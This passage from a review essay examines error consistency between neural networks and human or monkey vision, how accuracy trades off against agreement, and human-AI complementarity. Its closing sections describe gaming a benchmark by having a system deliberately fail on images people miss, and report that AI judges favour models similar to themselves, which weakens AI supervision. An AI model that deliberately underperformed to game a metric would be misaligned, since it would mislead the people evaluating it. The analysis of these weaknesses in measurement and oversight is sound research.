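For example, suppose the halves of a network correlate at 0.9, the halves of a monkey's neurons correlate at 0.4, and the network correlates with the monkey at 0.18. The corrected value is 0.18/√(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.30.

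The brain data came from two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. The recordings covered 100 neurons per monkey in V4 and IT, two brain areas involved in recognising objects.

| Comparison | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with 9 networks trained to resist adversarial images | 0.27 |
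| Monkeys with 13 networks trained on richer data | 0.24 |

Networks matched the monkeys about half as well as the monkeys matched each other. Among the 43 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to match the monkeys less (correlation −0.70). The networks resembled each other about as much as the two monkeys resembled each other, whereas in the 2020 study κ was much higher between networks than between people.

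The formulas are not the main reason for this disagreement. Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated κ on the monkey dataset, using a simple classifier to turn internal activity into answers. κ was 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.23 between networks on average, and 0.13 between networks and monkeys.

They then reanalysed the edge images from the 2020 study and found two other reasons. People and networks differed greatly in accuracy, which lowered κ between them. The method of converting a network's 1,000 ImageNet categories into 16 also heavily favoured some answers, and shared biases like this raise κ between networks, as in the "bottle" example. When the researchers replaced the conversion with a classifier trained on the networks' internal activity, κ between networks was no longer unusually high. But the new classifier had learned from edge images, so it also changed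 the networks' task.

Decision variable correlation avoids these biases because it doesn't depend on where an observer sets the boundary between two categories. It still requires an assumption about how the brain uses its neurons to decide. The monkeys only looked at the pictures, and the researchers calculated their "decisions" afterwards using the best linear boundary between categories. A monkey that had to choose might use the same information differently. The 0.57 figure also comes from a single pair of monkeys.

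### Does richer training data help?

The result for richer data seems to contradict the behavioural evidence from the model-vs-human benchmark, where models with larger training sets tended to have a higher κ with people. CLIP had the highest κ of the models tested in 2021.

Qian and colleagues suggest that accuracy could explain the behavioural gains. Richer data helps models recognise distorted images, which can bring their accuracy closer to people's and raise their maximum possible κ. Higher accuracy probably explains some of the improvement, but not CLIP's lead over ViT-L, a transformer that was about equally accurate.

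The 13 networks trained on richer data also provide little evidence about CLIP, because 11 came from two families of image classifiers and only one was a CLIP model. Their average was 0.05 below that of the ImageNet networks, a difference about as large as the standard deviation within each group.

Both results could be correct. One measure used neural activity from monkeys viewing undistorted objects on unrelated backgrounds, while the benchmark had people name objects in distorted pictures. Richer data might help a network cope with noise and blur as people do without making its internal responses to clear pictures more like a monkey's. To test this, researchers would need both measurements on the same images, preferably from people.

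### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Similar internal activity can be misleading too. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that good predictions don't show that two systems share a mechanism. For example, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in different ways.

Their strongest example concerns representational alignment, or how similarly two systems structure their internal representations of the same inputs. Researchers often measure it by calculating how much each system's responses differ between every pair of images, then correlating the two sets of differences.

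Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs with an added patch of pixels whose position indicated the category. The network learned to rely on the patch instead of the object. Yet when the researchers placed the patches close together for categories that produced similar activity in monkey IT, the network's representations matched the monkeys' about as well as those of networks trained on ordinary photographs. Decision variable correlation might avoid this problem, because it compares images within a category and the patch only distinguishes between categories. A misleading cue that varied from image to image could still affect it.

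Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely more on controlled experiments, which change one property of an image to test a specific hypothesis. For instance, comparing photographs with line drawings of the same objects tests how much recognition depends on shape. Brain-Score includes the 17 kinds of image from the model-vs-human benchmark but averages the results across them, so a model's overall score doesn't show whether the model uses shape or texture.

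They also call for "severe" tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in some relevant way. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses this part of their argument. A researcher who claims that networks mimic human vision needs to have run a test that could have shown otherwise, and it isn't enough for a model to predict data better than another model does.

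Unequal accuracy accounts for much of the near-zero κ from 2020, which Bowers and colleagues cite as a sign that networks and people differ. The networks' failure to recognise most of the edge images is better evidence of a difference.

### Replies to the critics

Wichmann and Geirhos, two of the researchers who introduced error consistency, were among those who replied. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) accept that some claims about networks were exaggerated and that important differences from human vision remain. But they argue that any such difference is only "a snapshot in time". Networks used to fail on distorted images and rely more on texture than shape, and some newer ones do neither. They also point out that for many of the psychological findings networks fail to explain, no other model that works on real images succeeds either. In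 a longer review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) call networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

However, Linsley and Serre (2023) argue in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* that networks' strategies are becoming less like people's as the networks become larger and more accurate. The monkey results are consistent with this, at least for networks trained on ImageNet. Linsley and Serre think better training data and learning algorithms could reverse the trend.

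In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that critics such as Bowers and colleagues propose no better model and would leave the field with a separate model for each phenomenon. They prefer to add more comparisons to shared benchmarks such as Brain-Score. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) make a different point in the title of their reply, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*. If networks are a way of expressing many hypotheses about vision, the failure of one network does not refute the rest.

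In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply that they never proposed abandoning networks. The first of the four approaches they recommend is to change the architecture and training of standard networks. The remaining dispute is whether a model of vision must be able to process photographs. Wichmann and colleagues value this ability because it makes a model easier to prove wrong. Bowers and colleagues consider it optional, and cite JIM, a model that recognises only simple line drawings but explains why people are sensitive to how an object's parts fit together.

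κ can't settle that dispute, because a model that can't process the test images has no errors to compare. It can still be part of the controlled experiments that the critics want, as in the blurring experiment, which changed only the detail in the images to test a specific explanation of why errors differ.

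## Whether agreement with people is a good benchmark target

A scientific model of human vision has to explain people's errors, so high error consistency (κ) with people counts in its favour. If people mistake a blurred bear for a dog and the model doesn't, the model is missing something about human vision, even though its answer is correct. For other purposes, agreement can be useless or harmful. A company that sorts photographs has no reason to reproduce the mistake, and a doctor who wants a second opinion on a scan gains little from a system that overlooks the same tumours.

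The model-vs-human benchmark reports accuracy, shape bias and κ, and treats higher values as better. Wolff and colleagues explain that it rewards accuracy because people usually did better than models on distorted images. While models were behind, improving their accuracy also made them more like people. Once a model passes human accuracy, further gains move it away from human performance.

### Why the most accurate model cannot have the highest κ

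Wolff and colleagues calculated the best combinations of accuracy and κ that any model could achieve on the benchmark. For each test condition, the method is as follows:

1. Fix the number of images that the model gets right.
2. Rank the images by how many participants recognised them, with an adjustment for each participant's accuracy.
3. Make the model right on the images at the top of the ranking and wrong on the rest. No other pattern with that number of correct answers has a higher average κ.
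4. Repeat for every possible number of correct answers.

They then combined the conditions and kept only the results that no other result beats on both accuracy and κ. On the resulting curve, κ peaks at 0.674, where accuracy is 67%, and falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%.

The peak is so high partly because each condition has few participants. Suppose five people took part and a model reproduced one person's results exactly. Its κ would be 1 with that person and about 0.43 with each of the others, an average of 0.54, although it had learned nothing about people in general. (Wolff and colleagues illustrate the point with one person who is always right and another who is always wrong. That example works for the share of matching results but not for κ, which is 0 with either person.)

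Correcting a model's errors can lower κ even if the model only makes mistakes that people also make. Suppose a person misses 28 of 100 images, and a model misses 20 of those 28 and no others. Their κ is 0.78. If the model learns to recognise 15 of the images it missed, κ falls to 0.24. A falling κ therefore doesn't show whether a very accurate model has developed new errors that people don't make or has fewer of the errors they do.

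Most current models are far from this limit on average. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, is 80% accurate on the benchmark and has a κ of 0.26, well below the maximum possible at that accuracy. The limit matters more on mild distortions, where the best models make almost no errors.

When a model is meant to describe human vision, the trade-off between accuracy and κ is not a flaw. People recognise about 72% of the benchmark's images, so a model that recognises 95% describes human vision poorly and should have a low κ. The accuracy score should be changed to reward closeness to 72%. For a classifier that only has to be correct, accuracy is enough and κ can be ignored.

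Wolff and colleagues think the formula is not the only cause of the trade-off, because a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't. This is probably true of many images. When the *LAION-C* team trained a model on the benchmark's distortions, its accuracy on images covered in patches rose from 25% to 67%, while the best person scored 36%. But people also make errors because their attention lapses and their perception is noisy, so a model that used the same features as people without these lapses would be more accurate than they are.

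One argument for giving even a practical classifier human-like vision is that it might cope better with unfamiliar situations. A model that recognises boats by the water around them will struggle with a boat in a car park. The best way to find that weakness is to test accuracy on boats in car parks, since κ also rewards a model for sharing human mistakes that nobody wants. *LAION-C* also argues that the best models now use several kinds of cue, so losing one no longer makes them fail.

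### Whether matching accuracy would repair the measure

Klein and colleagues advise choosing images that people get right half the time. This makes κ easier to interpret, but it doesn't help a model that gets everything right. The same is true of a measure in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023). They build a test set in which one observer is right on half of the images, then calculate how often a second observer's results match the first's. A perfect second observer matches half the time, the same as an unrelated one.

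A researcher could instead pick images on which the person and the model are equally accurate. If the person misses 28 images in 100 and the model misses 5, such a set must contain an unusually large share of the model's failures. Each model would also need its own set, so scores would no longer be comparable across models.

Another option is to make the images harder until the model is no more accurate than people. On *LAION-C*, harder images often reduce people's accuracy more than the model's, so equal accuracy would require showing the model a stronger distortion than people see. Blurring the model's input also means that the model and people see different images, but the limits of the human eye give a reason for that difference, which an arbitrary distortion lacks.

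A better fix is decision-margin consistency, which uses the model's margin on each image instead of only whether its answer was right. A model that is right on every image still has wide and narrow margins, so researchers can check whether its margins are narrowest on the images people get wrong. A single score may still not be enough, because Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of models changes with image difficulty.

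### Systems that people have to predict

People who use a classifier without inspecting every image have to judge when it is likely to fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that a human-AI team can perform much better when the person has an accurate idea of when the AI errs. If a model fails on the images that people find hard, users already have a rough idea of when it will fail.

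There is good evidence that people expect an AI to have human-like strengths and weaknesses, whether or not it does. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's success on a set of maths problems had no relation to how hard people found them, but participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its answers. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together even after they have seen evidence against it, and that they never fully learn its strengths and weaknesses. These expectations would mislead people less if the AI made human-like errors.

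Errors on easy items also make a classifier look worse than it is. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. A sentence that asks for pockets and a hood is easy to sort, while one that asks only for something new and cheap is impossible. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on impossible ones. Mistakes lowered people's estimates of a classifier's accuracy less when the sentences were harder for people to sort. This may be partly because nobody can recognise a mistake on a sentence that fits both labels.

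People may think less of a system without using it less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. They were 23 cents when the tool failed on simple diagrams and 25 cents when it failed on complex ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

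Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept unfamiliar errors if they are easy to learn. A calculator is very unlike a person, but people know what it can do and use it without hesitation. Their own tool was also fairly predictable, since it always failed at one end of the difficulty range.

Other experiments suggest that errors can be predictable without being human-like. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a video-game study in which researchers planted artificial failures in an AI. One failure occurred when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. No person would fail in that way, but players who understood the rule could avoid triggering it. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), people were better at predicting an image classifier's answers when they also saw similar images, a method that did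 not require the classifier to copy human mistakes.

For systems of this kind, the most direct measure is how well users predict the failures. κ is a reasonable substitute when users are new to a system and have only their own sense of difficulty to guide them. To test its value for images, researchers could give people several classifiers with the same accuracy but different κ and ask which answers they would rely on.

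### A second opinion

When a person and a model look at the same image, it helps if they make different mistakes. The table shows what happens when each is right on 80 of 100 images.

| κ between them | Both wrong | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 88 |
| 0 | 4 | 96 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 100 |

The last column shows how often at least one of the pair is right, which would be the pair's accuracy if every disagreement were settled correctly. In practice, the pair needs some way to settle disagreements.

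Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, used confidence to do this. They scrambled 1,200 ImageNet photographs with four levels of noise, and 145 people sorted them into 16 categories, rating their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks classified the same images. A statistical model then combined the judgments of pairs of observers. It treated each answer as the result of noisy evidence for every label, and estimated how strongly the two observers' evidence was correlated.

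The correlation was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, and only about 0.4 between a person and a network. For two equally good observers, the strength of the combined evidence is:

combined strength = individual strength × √(2 / (1 + correlation))

A second observer adds about 8% to the strength of the evidence at a correlation of 0.7, and about 20% at 0.4. A person could therefore gain more from a network than from another person, even if the network was slightly less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found such cases, as well as cases where adding a person to a more accurate network worked better than adding a second network.

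However, both partners have to be reasonably good. A person paired with a network outperforms both two people and two networks only if the network's evidence is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as strong as the person's. This range follows from the formula and correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used to predict when mixed pairs do better. AlexNet was often too weak to help.

Combining observers who make different errors helps much less without their confidence to indicate who is more likely to be right. On the noisiest images, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the method used both observers' confidence and corrected for their biases towards particular labels, but 63.6% of the time when it used the labels alone.

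Steyvers and colleagues conclude that a good AI adviser should be as independent of human judgement as possible. They note that this is the opposite of what researchers want from a model of human vision.

Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage with 13 networks trained on people's labels for small photographs. The networks were 84.5% to 90% accurate and the people about 82%, but people did better on the images where the networks had low confidence. A simple human-machine team also beat people alone, networks alone and pairs of networks. Careless human answers may account for some of the difference in errors, because people can slip on any image. Human and network errors were still partly related, as the networks did worse on images that people took longer to label or disagreed about.

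The same pattern appears outside vision. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared groups of three people with language models on judgements about AI safety. The groups were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. Always choosing the better answer would have given 78–79% accuracy for a human group paired with a model, and 75% for the two models paired together.

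*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models' errors did not meet the conditions for such a gain on a range of forecasting tasks, and that prompting models to make different errors had little effect.

A designer might want a model that agrees with people enough to earn their trust but also corrects their mistakes. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, one model cannot be the best at both, and that a small gain in agreement can cause a much larger loss in the model's ability to correct mistakes. The paper recommends combining separate models instead.

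### Models that check other models

Shared mistakes are also a danger when one AI system supervises another. Goel and colleagues studied this with their similarity score for multiple-choice answers, called CAPA. When the models report probabilities, the calculation starts from:

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ (first model's probability for an option × second model's probability for it)

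Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%. Under error consistency, these nearly identical models count as opposites, because one model's top choice is right and the other's is wrong. Their observed agreement in CAPA is about 50%, as it should be for two models that choose almost at random.

In the first experiment, nine models judged whether the free-text answers of 39 models were correct, without seeing the right answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across all pairs of judge and model, similarity and marks had an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because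 more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble good judges. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

A second experiment trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models gained 7.4 percentage points on average, and gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The smaller models' answers evidently contained some information that the larger models lacked. The smaller model got some questions right that the larger one got wrong even after training on the true answers. When trained on the smaller model's answers instead, the larger model got 42% of these questions right.

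Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, AI supervisors will become less independent as people rely on them more.

These results are correlations, and nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also points out a problem with CAPA's assumption that wrong answers spread evenly over the options. Under that assumption, two unrelated models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time on a question with three wrong options. But if each model picks one tempting wrong option 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, they agree 66% of the time without having anything else in common. This weakens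 CAPA as evidence that two models work alike, but a supervisor that picks the same wrong answer as the model can't help correct it, whatever the reason they agree.

More recent studies support this conclusion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that adding judges helps less than one would expect from their number. Checking a model for contradictions doesn't solve this problem, because a shared error can be consistent.

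A benchmark that led every model to agree very closely with people would also make the models agree more with each other. If two equally accurate models each had a κ of 0.8 with the same, equally accurate person, their κ with each other would have to be at least 0.6. Today's models score below 0.4 with people, which is too low to guarantee that they agree with each other more than expected by chance.

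### Whose errors set the target

Klein and colleagues report that each experiment in the model-vs-human benchmark typically takes its human errors from only four to six people. With four people, one participant with unusual eyesight or habits supplies a quarter of the data that models are compared with.

The participants also saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Someone who checks a classifier's output usually looks for longer, and will make fewer and different mistakes. Wolff and colleagues defend the short exposure because, with more time, lapses of attention and wrong clicks would cause a larger share of the errors, and the experiment would start to test visual reasoning as well as perception. This is a good defence for research on rapid recognition, but it doesn't justify using the same target for a system that works alongside people who can take their time.

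Little is known about whether people from different cultures would find the same images hard. The 19 participants in *LAION-C* were all university students. The researchers removed images that needed specific cultural knowledge, and broad categories such as "bird" and "chair" probably also reduce cultural differences. Both choices make the test fairer, but they leave out the images on which groups of people are most likely to disagree. A model with a high κ on the remaining images might still make errors more like one group's than another's on everyday photographs.

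Majority labels cause a separate problem because some people disagree with them. Papenmeier and colleagues also tested classifiers that always gave the "correct" label. People judged such a classifier less accurate when a third of the sentences were difficult and a third impossible than when all were easy, evidently because some participants disagreed with the official labels. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an alternative by Gordon and colleagues, which compares a classifier with each annotator's own stable opinion. The model-vs-human benchmark mostly avoids the problem because its labels come from the undistorted photographs and it calculates κ with each person separately. For natural photographs that people label differently, the full distribution of answers is a better target than any single label.

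### Raising the score without more human-like vision

Replacing a network's texture answers with unrelated labels can greatly raise its shape bias, because the measure excludes those labels. If a network names the shape on 200 of the 1,280 cue-conflict images and the texture on 750, its shape bias is 21%. Changing 740 of the texture answers to unrelated labels raises it to 95%, about the same as a person's.

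Wolff and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They reply that, in their own results, blurring reduced overall accuracy by only six percentage points, so the higher shape bias did not come from a large loss of accuracy. On cue-conflict images, the simplest safeguard is to report the share of all images on which a model names the shape. By that measure, the network in the example would score 16% both before and after the change.

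κ is harder to raise by making a model worse. Suppose a model is 95% accurate, a person is 72% accurate, and the person also misses every image that the model misses. Their κ is 0.24. If the model then gives enough random wrong answers to bring its accuracy down to 72%, κ falls to about 0.14. Random errors reduce any positive κ, because they have no relation to the images that people miss.

A developer could take an excellent classifier, train a second network to predict which images people will misclassify, and have the system deliberately give wrong answers on those images. κ could then become very high without any change in how the classifier recognises objects. Even absurd errors would count as agreement, because κ ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. Misclassification agreement would be low for a system that made errors such as calling a blurred bear a bicycle, but not for one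 that had also learned which wrong labels people choose.

Tuning a model on the benchmark is a less obvious way to inflate its score. This may have happened with the learned filter in the blurring study. A fairer test would fit the filter using some of the images and participants, then measure κ on different images with different participants. This would show whether the filter had only been fit to the habits of a few people, but it wouldn't detect a system designed to fail.
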